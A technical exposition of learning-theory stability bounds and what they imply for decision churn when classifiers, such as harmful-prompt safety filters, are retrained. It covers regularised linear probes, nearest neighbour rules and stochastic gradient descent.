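The training loss $R_{\text{emp}}$ is the classifier's average loss on the examples it was trained on, and the test loss $R$ is its expected loss on a new example. The generalisation gap is $R - R_{\text{emp}}$. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and $M$ and the algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set,

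$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

To prove this, they treat the gap as a function of the $n$ training examples and bound how much it can change when one example is replaced. The replacement changes the loss on every input by at most $2\beta$, so the test loss also changes by at most $2\beta$. In the training loss, the losses on the other $n-1$ examples change by at most $2\beta$ each, and the replaced example's term can change by as much as $M$ but has a weight of $1/n$. The training loss therefore changes by at most $2\beta + M/n$, and the gap by at most $c = 4\beta + M/n$.

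We can now apply McDiarmid's inequality, a concentration inequality for any function of $n$ independent variables in which changing one variable changes the function by at most $c$. Such a function exceeds its mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2\varepsilon^2/(nc^2))$. The function could in principle differ from its mean by about $nc$, but only if nearly all the variables moved it in the same direction. Because the variables are independent, their effects mostly cancel out, and deviations much larger than $\sqrt{n}\,c$ are rare.

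We still need to bound the mean gap. A training example and a new example come from the same population, and the only difference is that the algorithm was trained on one of them. Exchanging the two changes the expected loss by at most $2\beta$, so the mean gap is at most $2\beta$. Setting the probability bound in McDiarmid's inequality equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the rest of the bound.

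The bound is useful when $\beta$ shrinks like $1/n$. If $\beta = k/n$ for a constant $k$, the factor $4n\beta + M$ equals $4k + M$ for any $n$, and the bound on the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\beta$ shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, then $4n\beta$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$ and cancels the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator. With $\beta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound stays at about 4.9 or more for any amount of data, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1.

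### How regularised convex methods achieve it

Many classical methods minimise the average training loss plus a penalty on large weights. A linear probe is a good example. It gives an input with feature vector $\phi(x)$ the raw score $w \cdot \phi(x)$, and training picks the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, z_i) + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the loss is convex in the raw score and changes by at most $\sigma$ per unit of raw score, and no feature vector is longer than $\kappa$. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that uniform stability then holds with

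$$\beta \le \frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}$$

This holds because the penalty makes the objective a bowl whose slope rises by at least $2\lambda$ for each unit of distance from the minimum. Each training example is one of $n$ terms in an average and contributes a slope of at most $\sigma\kappa/n$, so deleting it can move the minimum by at most $\sigma\kappa/(2\lambda n)$. The raw score of any input then moves by at most $\kappa$ times this distance, and the loss by at most $\sigma$ times the change in score. The same result covers kernel methods such as support vector machines, though Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether it extends to classifiers with an intercept, a constant added to every score.

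For example, in a logistic regression probe with $\sigma = 1$, feature vectors of length 1, $\lambda = 0.025$ and 100,000 training examples, replacing one example moves any raw score by at most $1/(\lambda n) = 0.0004$. The sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so the final score moves by at most 0.0001. The penalty is fairly strong and keeps every final score between about 0.09 and 0.91.

Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019) conclude in *Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression* that logistic regression is uniformly stable with a squared penalty but not stable without one. Without the penalty, stability depends on how curved the training loss is in its flattest direction. If the loss is almost flat there, one training example can move the minimum a long way.

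Bousquet and Elisseeff note that a stable algorithm has to accept more training errors than one that simply minimises them. For penalised methods, their bound on the generalisation gap is of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt{n})$, so it is informative only when $\lambda$ is well above $1/\sqrt{n}$. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ for accuracy may well choose a value too small for the bound to be informative. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train deep networks, can also be uniformly stable, but only under its own conditions.

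### Sharper bounds since 2002

Later work removed most of the looseness in the bound's stability term. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) made the first large improvement, and *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2019) came close to the best possible rate. *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) simplified the term further but kept a factor of $\log n$, which *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed. In the table, $\gamma$ is the largest change in loss from replacing one example, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The table omits constant factors.

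| Work | Year | Stability term in the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | 2002 | $\gamma\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ |
| Feldman and Vondrak | 2018 | $\sqrt{\gamma\log(1/\delta)}$ |
| Feldman and Vondrak | 2019 | $\gamma\log n\,\log(n/\delta)$ |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy | 2019 | $\gamma\log n\,\log(1/\delta)$ |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | 2026 | $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ |

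With enough data, an algorithm with $\gamma$ near $1/\sqrt{n}$ now has a meaningful guarantee. When $\beta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the 2002 bound stays at 4.9. With Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's constants, the gap for ten million examples is at most about 0.17, with 95% probability, but for 100,000 examples their bound is still above 1.

Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed a uniformly stable algorithm whose gap reaches the new bound up to a constant factor, which leaves little room to improve the bound in general. The algorithm is artificial and uses a number of features that grows exponentially with $n$, so a real training method may well have a smaller gap. But proving this would require knowing more about the method than its stability constant and the range of its loss.

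Each of these bounds also contains a term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) note in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate $O(1/n)$* that this term remains even for an algorithm that always returns the same classifier. Such an algorithm has zero churn, but its training loss still differs from its test loss because the training set is a random sample.

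### Good generalisation with high churn

A small generalisation gap means that one classifier's average loss is about the same on training examples and new ones. Churn is how often two classifiers make different decisions on the same input, so the gap tells us almost nothing about churn.

An algorithm can generalise well and still produce high churn, as an artificial example shows. Suppose two fixed filters, A and B, are each wrong on 10% of inputs, but never on the same ones. The algorithm counts the harmful examples in the training set and returns A if the count is even and B if it is odd. Because neither filter is fitted to the data, training and test error will both be close to 10% for any large training set, so the generalisation gap is close to zero. Yet adding a single harmful example switches the filter and changes 20% of decisions. Two independent training sets give different filters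 about half the time, so the expected churn between them is about 10%.

This algorithm has perfect error stability because A and B have the same error rate, but its hypothesis stability under the 0-1 loss is poor. Real training methods do not count examples in this way, but they can also produce different classifiers that are equally good on average, as in the ImageNet runs of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. A bound on churn has to come from stability itself, not from the generalisation bound that follows from it.

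### From stable scores to stable decisions

Uniform stability cannot apply directly to yes/no decisions. Under the 0-1 loss, a change in the training set either leaves the loss on an input unchanged or changes it by 1, so Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that the uniform stability constant must be 0 or 1. It is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same decisions, whatever its training data. Any algorithm that learns from its data has at least one training set and one input for which a single example changes the decision, and because the constant measures the worst case, it is then 1.

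They therefore define stability for scores. An algorithm has classification stability $\beta$ if deleting one example moves the score of any input by at most $\beta$. They then replace the 0-1 loss with one that is 1 when the raw score is on the wrong side of the threshold, falls linearly to 0 as the score moves a set distance onto the right side, and stays at 0 beyond that. This loss changes gradually with the score, so the generalisation bound applies to it. It is also never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so a bound on it also limits the error rate.

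With that distance set to one unit of raw score, the 2002 bound for the probe with $\lambda = 0.025$ puts the test error at most 31 percentage points above the training value of the gradual loss, with 95% probability. The constants from Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen reduce this to about 13 points. Both bounds are weak guarantees of accuracy, and neither limits how many decisions change.

*Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024), which studies classifiers that choose among several labels, points out that stable predicted probabilities do not imply a stable label, because an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change the label. But a small change can flip the label only for inputs already close to the threshold, which is enough to bound churn.

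Suppose replacing one training example moves any input's score by at most $b$. Replace $m$ examples one at a time, retraining after each replacement. Each step moves the score by at most $b$, so after $m$ steps it has moved by at most $mb$. If the old score $s_0(x)$ was further than $mb$ from the threshold $\tau$, the new score is still on the same side. Only inputs within $mb$ of the threshold can flip, and therefore

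$$C \le P\big[\,|s_0(X) - \tau| \le mb\,\big]$$

*Stable and Fair Classification* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2019) proves a version of this for a single replaced example. The bound depends only on the old filter's scores, so a developer who knows $b$ can compute it on unlabelled traffic before retraining. It also holds for any new examples, even ones from a different population or chosen by an attacker. If the developer also moves the threshold, the size of that move must be added to $mb$.

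With $b = 0.0001$, as for the probe, replacing 1,000 of the 100,000 training examples moves any score by at most 0.1. If the threshold is 0.5 and 3% of traffic scores between 0.4 and 0.6, churn is at most 3%. This share may be higher among harmful prompts, since the ones that are hard to recognise may score close to the threshold. If 15% of harmful prompts score between 0.4 and 0.6, churn among them is at most 15%.

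| Examples replaced | Largest change in any score | Old scores that could flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0 to 1 |

Replacing all 100,000 examples raises the limit on the change in a score to 10. Scores range only from 0 to 1, so the bound is uninformative. It is already uninformative at 5,000 replacements, or 5% of the data.

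Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because for penalised convex methods with a fixed $\lambda$, $b$ shrinks like $1/n$, so $mb$ depends only on the fraction of examples replaced. With a million training examples, the probe's $b$ would be 0.00001, and replacing all of them would again give a limit of 10. The margin bound is useful for a small correction to a large training set, but not for a filter trained on entirely new data.

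Watson-Daniels and colleagues avoid the jump at the threshold in another way. They use smooth churn, a relaxed version of churn that includes a confidence threshold. Under a stability assumption, they bound the smooth churn between any two models from the sets of nearly equally good models around an old and an updated baseline.

### Changing many examples at once

The limit $mb$ allows for the case where all $m$ replacements move a score in the same direction. With random replacements, some would raise the score and others would lower it, so much of the effect would cancel out. It therefore makes sense to directly study the effect of changing $m$ examples.

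Liang and Barber (2025) define $m$-stability in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*. They compare a model trained on $n$ examples with one trained on the same examples plus $m$ more from the same population, and take the average absolute difference between their predictions on a new input. A second version swaps $m$ examples for new ones instead of adding them. They used $m$-stability to prove that certain prediction intervals are reliable, but the second version is also close to measuring how much a filter's scores change when it is retrained on partly new data.

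Liang and Barber prove that swapping $m$ training examples moves predictions, on average, by at most $m$ times as much as swapping one. They then show that predictions often move far less than this limit. In a simulation with 500 training examples and 40 input features, they added up to 25 examples and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. Predictions from ridge regression (linear regression with a squared penalty), decision trees and random forests moved much less than the corresponding limit for added examples, but those from nearest neighbour rules moved by fairly close to the limit.

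They also prove that for ridge regression, when $m$ is no larger than $n$, the average change is at most of order $\sqrt{m}/n$, while the simple limit would be of order $m/n$. Another of their results covers bagging, which averages the predictions of $B$ models trained on random subsets of the data. If each subset contains half the data, adding 1,000 examples to 100,000 moves the averaged score by at most $0.05 + 1/\sqrt{B}$ on average. This bound holds for any underlying training method with outputs between 0 and 1, convex or not.

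An average change in scores still leads to a bound on churn, though a weaker one. Let $a$ be the average change. By Markov's inequality, a score moves by more than $t$ with probability at most $a/t$. A decision can flip only if the old score was within $t$ of the threshold or the score moved by more than $t$, so for any $t$ the expected churn satisfies

$$E[C] \le P\big[\,|s_0(X) - \tau| \le t\,\big] + \frac{a}{t}$$

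Suppose one swap moves scores by 0.0001 on average and the change grows like $\sqrt{m}$. Replacing all 100,000 examples then moves scores by about 0.032 on average. If 3% of traffic lies within 0.1 of the threshold, taking $t = 0.1$ limits expected churn to $3\% + 0.032/0.1 = 35\%$. This guarantee is weak, but the worst-case argument gave none.

Proofs of this kind need a training method simple enough to analyse, and Liang and Barber note that most modern methods are not. Testing cannot fully replace proof, and they cite a 2023 result by Kim and Barber that, without further assumptions, no test for certifying an arbitrary algorithm as stable can have much more power than random guessing. A developer can still retrain a filter on changed data and measure how far the scores move, but the result is only an estimate for that filter and population and does not bound the worst case.

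## Nearest neighbour rules under deletion and under a new sample

Nearest neighbour rules are simple to analyse because training only stores the examples. To classify an input, the rule finds the $k$ stored examples closest to it and takes a majority vote of their labels. A safety filter of this kind would turn each prompt into a vector, compare it with the vectors of prompts that people have labelled, and flag it if most of its $k$ nearest neighbours are labelled harmful. An odd $k$ rules out tied votes. The results below assume a distance that doesn't depend on the training examples, so they don't cover learned distances.

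*Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimate for stable predictors* (Cornec, 2018) credits Luc Devroye and Terry Wagner with introducing algorithmic stability in 1979. They used it to show how well one can estimate the error of a nearest neighbour rule by testing the rule on examples left out of training.

### Deleting one example

Deleting an example can change the decision on an input only if the example is one of that input's $k$ nearest neighbours. Otherwise the same $k$ examples vote as before. Every input has exactly $k$ neighbours among the $n$ training examples, and because the examples are independent draws from one population, each is equally likely to be one of them. A given example is therefore a neighbour of a random new input with probability $k/n$, so

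$$P[\,\text{the decision changes}\,] \le \frac{k}{n}$$

This is hypothesis stability of $k/n$ under the 0-1 loss. Arsov and colleagues write out the proof for $k = 1$, where each training example has a region of inputs closer to it than to any other example. The $n$ regions divide the whole space, so on average a region contains $1/n$ of the inputs.

With 100,000 examples and $k = 25$, deleting one example changes at most 0.025% of decisions on average. The bound holds for any population, however noisy the labels are.

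The rule's score is the share of harmful labels among the $k$ nearest neighbours, so in the worst case one deletion moves it by $1/k$, however large the training set is. For $k = 25$ that is 0.04, compared with less than 0.0001 for the regularised probe in the previous section. Suppose all 25 neighbours of a prompt are harmful and the next nearest examples are benign. Someone who can choose which of the 100,000 training examples to delete can lower the score from 1 to 0.48 by deleting 13 of those neighbours, and the filter then passes the prompt.

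### Deleting or replacing many examples

If a developer deletes 1,000 examples at random, adding up the bound for single deletions gives about 25%. Devroye and Wagner proved a sharper bound, which Celisse and Mary-Huard (2015), in *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation for estimating the risk of the k-Nearest Neighbor*, use to study cross-validation. Deleting $p$ of the $n$ examples changes the decision on a new input with probability at most

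$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{p\sqrt{k}}{n}$$

For $n = 100{,}000$, $k = 25$ and $p = 1{,}000$, this is $1.596 \times 1{,}000 \times 5 / 100{,}000$, or about 8%.

The bound contains $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$ because a single neighbour rarely decides the vote. Even if labels were assigned by coin flip, only 31% of votes among 25 neighbours would end 13 to 12, and losing one neighbour can't change any other result. The chance of such a close vote shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and multiplying this by $k/n$ gives $\sqrt{k}/n$. With coin-flip labels, 1,000 deletions would change about 2% of decisions, a quarter of the bound.

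Celisse and Mary-Huard call the bound meaningful only when $p$ is at most $\sqrt{k}$, which is five deletions here. That limit seems too cautious for this example, because deleting the 1,000 examples one at a time and adding up the bounds for $p = 1$ also gives a total of 8.0%.

The bound gets worse as $k$ grows, even though averaging over more neighbours should make decisions steadier, because each example then votes on more inputs and the bound has to cover populations in which nearly every vote is close. Celisse and Mary-Huard prove that the rate $\sqrt{k}/n$ can't be improved without assumptions about the population. Their example has two possible inputs, each always in a different class, and $k$ is at least half the size of the training set. Nobody would choose such a large $k$ in practice. In their simulations, the effect of deleting one example shrank faster with $n$ when $k$ was proportional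 to $\sqrt{n}$.

Replacing $p$ examples at most doubles the bound for deleting them. If the old and new filters share $n - p$ examples, a third filter can be trained on those alone. There are only two possible decisions, so whenever the old and new filters disagree on an input, one of them also disagrees with the third. Each differs from the third by $p$ deletions, so each disagrees with it at most 8% of the time, and the old and new filters disagree with each other at most 16% of the time. Liang and Barber prove the same doubling for average changes in scores.

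| Examples changed, out of 100,000 | Most decisions changed by deletion | Most decisions changed by replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 24% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 80% | no information |

The replacement bound stops being useful at about 3,100 examples, where it reaches 50%. Given the shared examples, the old and new filters have the same probability $q$ of flagging any given input, so they disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is never more than 50%.

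All these figures depend on the changed examples being a random selection from the population. A developer who deletes every example of one kind of scam could change most decisions about that scam while changing hardly any others.

Liang and Barber also bound the change in the score itself. For labels of 0 and 1, their result implies that adding $m$ examples to $n$ existing ones moves the score by at most $m/(n+m)$ on average, for any $k$. On average, $km/(n+m)$ of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in the enlarged set are new. Each new neighbour replaces an old one and moves the score by at most $1/k$, so $k$ cancels. The same bound applies to deletion, so deleting 1,000 of 100,000 examples moves scores by at most 0.01 on average.

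Unlike their bound for ridge regression, this bound grows in proportion to $m$, probably because there is little to cancel out. Deleting 1,000 examples at random leaves all 25 neighbours of a typical input in place, and an input that does lose a neighbour usually loses only one.

### A new sample and one neighbour

When a developer retrains on entirely new data, the bounds above allow every decision to change. For $k = 1$, though, we can calculate the effect of retraining directly.

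Let $h$ be the probability that an input is harmful, given its vector. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because annotators disagree or because the vector leaves out something relevant. In a very large training set, the nearest neighbour's vector is almost identical to the input's. If $h$ varies smoothly with the vector, the neighbour is therefore labelled harmful with probability close to $h$.

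Now train two one-neighbour filters on independent samples. Each copies the label of its own nearest neighbour, and those two labels are independent, so in the limit of large samples the filters disagree with probability

$$2h(1-h)$$

The rule's error rate has the same limit as its churn. A filter is wrong when the neighbour's label differs from the input's own label, and these two labels are also independent, each harmful with probability $h$. For $h = 0.1$, churn and error are both 18%. The best possible classifier would always pass such an input and be wrong 10% of the time.

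More data doesn't reduce this churn. Deleting one of 100,000 examples changes at most 0.001% of the one-neighbour rule's decisions, and deleting one of ten million changes at most 0.00001%. Two filters trained on independent samples of either size still disagree on 18% of inputs when $h = 0.1$. A rule can be extremely stable under one deletion and still churn at its own error rate, because retraining on a new sample replaces every example, which changes every input's neighbour.

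The one-neighbour rule also shows why hypothesis stability is weaker than the uniform stability behind Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound on the generalisation gap. Deleting an example has a tiny effect on average, but the rule's training error is useless as a guide to performance. As Cornec points out, the training error is zero whatever the true error, since each training example is its own nearest neighbour.

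### More neighbours

A vote among several neighbours evens out some of the randomness in the labels. If the training set is large enough for all $k$ neighbours to be very close to the input, the number of harmful labels among them follows a binomial distribution. Let $P$ be the probability that a majority are harmful. Two filters trained on independent samples then disagree with probability $2P(1-P)$, which gives:

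| $k$ | Churn, $h = 0.1$ | Error, $h = 0.1$ | Churn, $h = 0.4$ | Error, $h = 0.4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 48% | 48% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 12.2% | 46% | 47% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 10.7% | 43% | 46% |
| 25 | below 0.001% | 10.0% | 26% | 43% |
| 101 | below 0.001% | 10.0% | 4% | 40% |

Using five neighbours removes most of the churn when $h = 0.1$, but when $h = 0.4$, churn is still 26% with 25 neighbours. As the number of neighbours $k$ grows, the remaining churn is increasingly confined to inputs with $h$ close to one half.

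Sun, Qiao and Cheng (2014), in *Stabilized Nearest Neighbor Classifier and Its Statistical Properties*, work out how much churn remains over the whole population. They study cross-sample churn, the expected churn between classifiers trained on independent samples from the same population, and call it classification instability. Their theorem gives its value for large $n$:

$$C \approx \frac{B_3}{\sqrt{k}}$$

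The vote share for an input with $h$ near one half has a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. Decisions are therefore unstable only for inputs with $h$ in a band around one half. The width of this band and the share of inputs in it both shrink like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

The constant $B_3$ depends on how many inputs are near the boundary where $h = 1/2$ and how steeply $h$ changes there. It equals $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, times the density of $h$ at $1/2$. If 1% of inputs have $h$ between 0.495 and 0.505, the density is about 1. Churn is then about 5.6% with 100 neighbours and 2.8% with 400.

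The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a bounded region with no very sparse parts. Near the boundary, both classes must have smooth densities, and $h$ must cross one half with a nonzero slope, since a broad plateau at one half would keep many inputs unstable. The number of neighbours $k$ must grow with $n$, but more slowly than $n$, and must be at least $(\log n)^2$. This excludes $k = 1$, where churn need not shrink. For $n = 100{,}000$ the lower limit is about 133, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover $k = 25$ either.

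A developer can't keep raising $k$ to reduce churn, because more distant neighbours are less informative about the input. Under the theorem's assumptions, the most accurate $k$ grows like $n^{4/(d+4)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and churn then falls like $n^{-2/(d+4)}$. Halving churn takes $2^{(d+4)/2}$ times as much data, which is 8 times in two dimensions, 128 times in ten and about four million times in forty. Vectors that represent text often have hundreds of dimensions. They may vary mainly in far fewer directions, which would reduce the data needed, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

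### Weights chosen for stability

The neighbours need not have equal votes. If the $i$-th nearest neighbour has weight $w_i$ and the weights sum to one, Sun and colleagues show that churn is approximately

$$C \approx B_3 \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights of $1/k$, this reduces to $B_3/\sqrt{k}$. Spreading the weight over more neighbours lowers churn, but it also gives distant examples more influence and so adds bias. Richard Samworth had already found the weights that minimise error in 2012. Sun and colleagues instead minimise

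$$\Big(\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i w_i}{n^{2/d}}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2, \qquad \alpha_i = i^{1+2/d} - (i-1)^{1+2/d}$$

The first term measures the bias from distant neighbours, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily instability counts against it. The solution, which they call the stabilised nearest neighbour classifier, gives weight to the nearest $k^*$ examples:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{k^*}\left(1 + \frac{d}{2} - \frac{d\,\alpha_i}{2(k^*)^{2/d}}\right)$$

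In two dimensions, the weights decrease linearly with neighbour rank. With $k^* = 4$ they are about 0.44, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.06. One value of $\lambda$ gives Samworth's weights. Raising $\lambda$ above that value increases $k^*$, and in the limit every training example has equal weight. The filter then gives every input the more common label, so churn is essentially zero but the filter is useless.

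Between those extremes, the extra stability can come with little loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested their formulas on 500 artificial training examples with two features and two overlapping classes. Their weights covered 19 neighbours, compared with 16 for Samworth's.

| | Stabilised weights | Samworth's weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Churn predicted by the theorem | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| Churn measured | 7.9% | 8.6% |
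| Error measured | 21.52% | 21.61% |

The best possible error in this example is 21.5%. For large samples, the theory predicts that the stabilised weights reduce churn by 8% and raise the excess over the best possible error by 3%. The error rises only slightly because most disagreements are about inputs with $h$ close to one half, where either decision is wrong about half the time.

### Churn in experiments

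Sun and colleagues also compared the stabilised classifier with ordinary nearest neighbours, Samworth's weights and a bagged version in larger experiments. In 13 simulated settings with 200 training examples, the stabilised classifier always had the lowest churn. In one simulation with ten features, the other methods were at least five times as unstable as the stabilised classifier. On four medical and credit datasets with between 267 and 690 examples, the stabilised classifier again had significantly lower churn than the others, and its error did not differ significantly from that of Samworth's weights.

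That fivefold gap probably overstates the effect of the weights. The tuning procedure for the stabilised classifier keeps the 10% of candidate settings with the lowest estimated error, then picks the one among them with the least estimated churn. Ordinary nearest neighbours was tuned for error alone, so part of the advantage may come from the tuning. In the ten-feature problem, the classes are split one-third to two-thirds and overlap so much that the lowest possible error is about 31%. Always choosing the more common class gives 33% error and no churn, so a method that heavily favours that class would do well on both measures.

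Qiao, Duan and Cheng (2019) report results on larger datasets in *Rates of Convergence for Large-scale Nearest Neighbor Classification*. They chose $k$ for each dataset by cross-validation and averaged over 500 repetitions.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Test error | Cross-sample churn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupancy | 20,560 | 6 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| HTRU2 | 17,898 | 8 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
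| Musk 2 | 6,598 | 166 | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Gisette | 6,000 | 5,000 | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Musk 1 | 476 | 166 | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 18.9% | 3.5% |
| SUSY | 5,000,000 | 18 | 21.0% | 7.4% |

Churn is higher than test error on the three datasets with more than 100 features and lower on the other four. This fits the theory, since neighbours are further away when there are more dimensions, but those three datasets also have the fewest examples. Credit has a higher test error than Musk 1 but less than a sixth of the churn, so its classifiers must make mostly the same mistakes each time.

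Qiao and colleagues split the training data into parts, ran a nearest neighbour rule on each and took a majority vote, mainly to speed up classification. Splitting SUSY into about 100 parts reduced churn from 7.4% to 4.7% and made classification 88 times as fast, but error rose from 21.0% to 22.3%. On Credit, splitting into about 20 parts raised churn from 3.5% to 4.2%, so splitting isn't a dependable way to stabilise a filter.

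A larger $k$ can make a safety filter miss rare kinds of attack, and overall error may not reveal this. Suppose the training set contains only ten examples of a new kind of attack and the examples around them are benign. With $k = 25$, at least 15 of the neighbours of any such attack are benign, so the filter passes it every time. With $k = 5$, the filter could catch the attack, but its decisions on borderline prompts would change more from one training sample to the next.

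## Why stability results fail to transfer to deep networks

On average, deleting one training example changes at most a fraction $k/n$ of the decisions made by a $k$-nearest-neighbour rule trained on $n$ examples. The proof assumes that each example has only local influence, that the distance between inputs stays fixed, and that training involves no random choices. A deep network satisfies none of these conditions.

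### What becomes of each premise

In a nearest neighbour rule, a training example affects only the inputs near it. Every input to a deep network passes through the same weights, and each training example can adjust nearly all of them. Training on a labelled prompt about phishing can therefore change the score of a prompt about chemistry. The change may be tiny, but distant inputs are no longer guaranteed to be unaffected, so the $k/n$ argument doesn't apply.

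A linear probe has shared weights, as a deep network does, but its stability can still be guaranteed because its training objective is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum. A deep network's objective has many minima, and a small change can determine which one training reaches.

The second premise is that distances don't depend on the training examples. A network learns its own internal states, and these determine which prompts it treats as similar. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks from almost identical weights and compared their internal states using CKA, which measures how closely two networks agree on which inputs are similar. The earlier in training the difference was introduced, and the larger it was, the less the two networks agreed. Retraining can therefore give every input new neighbours, even if the labelled examples are the same.

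The third premise, that the training set alone determines the classifier, is easy to overlook. It holds for a nearest neighbour filter, but a network also depends on the random seed. For a network, the effect of deleting a training example is therefore undefined until we specify which seeds to compare.

Any guarantee about churn in deep networks must rest on something other than these stability results, but the results' failure to transfer does not prove that deep networks churn more than nearest neighbour rules.

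### Nearest neighbours on frozen embeddings

Some filters fall between the two cases, such as a nearest neighbour filter that gets its vectors from a pretrained embedding model. The embedding model is a deep network, but it counts as a fixed function in the proof if it wasn't trained on the filter's labelled prompts and its weights never change. The nearest neighbour guarantees then hold, including the limit of about 8% on the decisions that change when the developer deletes 1,000 of 100,000 examples at random.

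The stability bounds hold only if the developer keeps the same embedding model. A new model can change every distance between prompts even when the labelled prompts stay the same, and the bounds don't limit the resulting churn.

### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved stability without any appeal to locality. They studied stochastic gradient descent, which picks a random training example at each step and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss on it:

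$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla \ell(w_t; z_{i_t})$$

The proof compares two runs that make the same random choices on training sets differing in one example. Let $G$ be the steepest slope of the loss on any example and $H$ the fastest rate at which the slope changes as the weights move. A step uses the differing example with probability $1/n$, and the distance between the two runs' weights then grows by at most $2\alpha_t G$. Otherwise both runs use the same example, and how the distance changes depends on the shape of the loss.

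If the loss is convex and $\alpha_t \le 2/H$, a step on a shared example never pushes the runs further apart. The distance grows only through the rare steps on the differing example, so after $T$ steps the expected loss on any input differs by at most

$$\frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

With a penalty on large weights, the loss has upward curvature of at least $\mu > 0$ everywhere. Each step on an example the two runs share then moves their weights closer together, and with a constant step size of at most $1/H$ the bound becomes $2G^2/(\mu n)$, however long training lasts.

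Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, showed that neither rate can be improved in general. They also found that a much smaller penalty can be enough when the data vary sufficiently in every direction they span. For linear models with losses such as squared error, a penalty of order $1/n^4$ then gives average stability of order $1/n$.

Without convexity, even a step on a shared example can stretch the distance by a factor of up to $1 + \alpha_t H$. These factors multiply, so if $\alpha_t H$ is always 0.01, 10,000 steps can stretch the distance by a factor of up to about $10^{43}$.

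Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by requiring step sizes to shrink at least as fast as $c/t$. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until the differing example first comes up, which happens within the first $t_0$ steps with probability at most $t_0/n$. By the time the runs separate, the steps are usually small. For losses between 0 and 1, with $q = Hc$, the change in expected loss is at most

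$$\frac{1 + 1/q}{n-1}\,(2cG^2)^{1/(q+1)}\;T^{\,q/(q+1)}$$

### Why the non-convex bound says little in practice

Leaving out the constants, the bound is $T^{q/(q+1)}/n$. It reaches 1, where it says nothing, after $n^{1+1/q}$ steps. For 100,000 training examples, used one at a time, this gives:

| $q$ | Steps until the bound reaches 1 | Passes through the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 billion | 100,000 |
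| 2 | 32 million | 316 |
| 10 | 316,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 112,000 | 1.1 |

The favorable results in the first two rows require step sizes that hardly anyone would use. With $\alpha_t = c/t$, the step size falls to a hundred-thousandth of its starting value by the end of the first pass, whereas developers usually keep it much closer to its peak for most of training. The bound covers a constant step size $\alpha$ over $T$ steps only if $c$ is at least $\alpha T$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $H = 10$, $G = 1$ and ten passes through the data, $q$ is 100,000 and the full bound is about 10, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

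A better proof alone would not fix this. For constant step sizes, Zhang and colleagues constructed a smooth non-convex loss for which changing one example makes a difference of at least $\exp(aT/2)/n^2$, where $a$ is a positive constant. Any useful bound therefore has to assume more about the loss or the data.

Full gradient descent, which uses every example at each step, can be unstable even in simple cases. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) gives a non-convex problem in which replacing one training example changes the loss on some input by at least one half, for training sets of any size. This happens after enough steps, from starting weights that random initialisation can produce. Stochastic gradient descent is stable on the same problem, but the paper leaves open whether that holds more generally.

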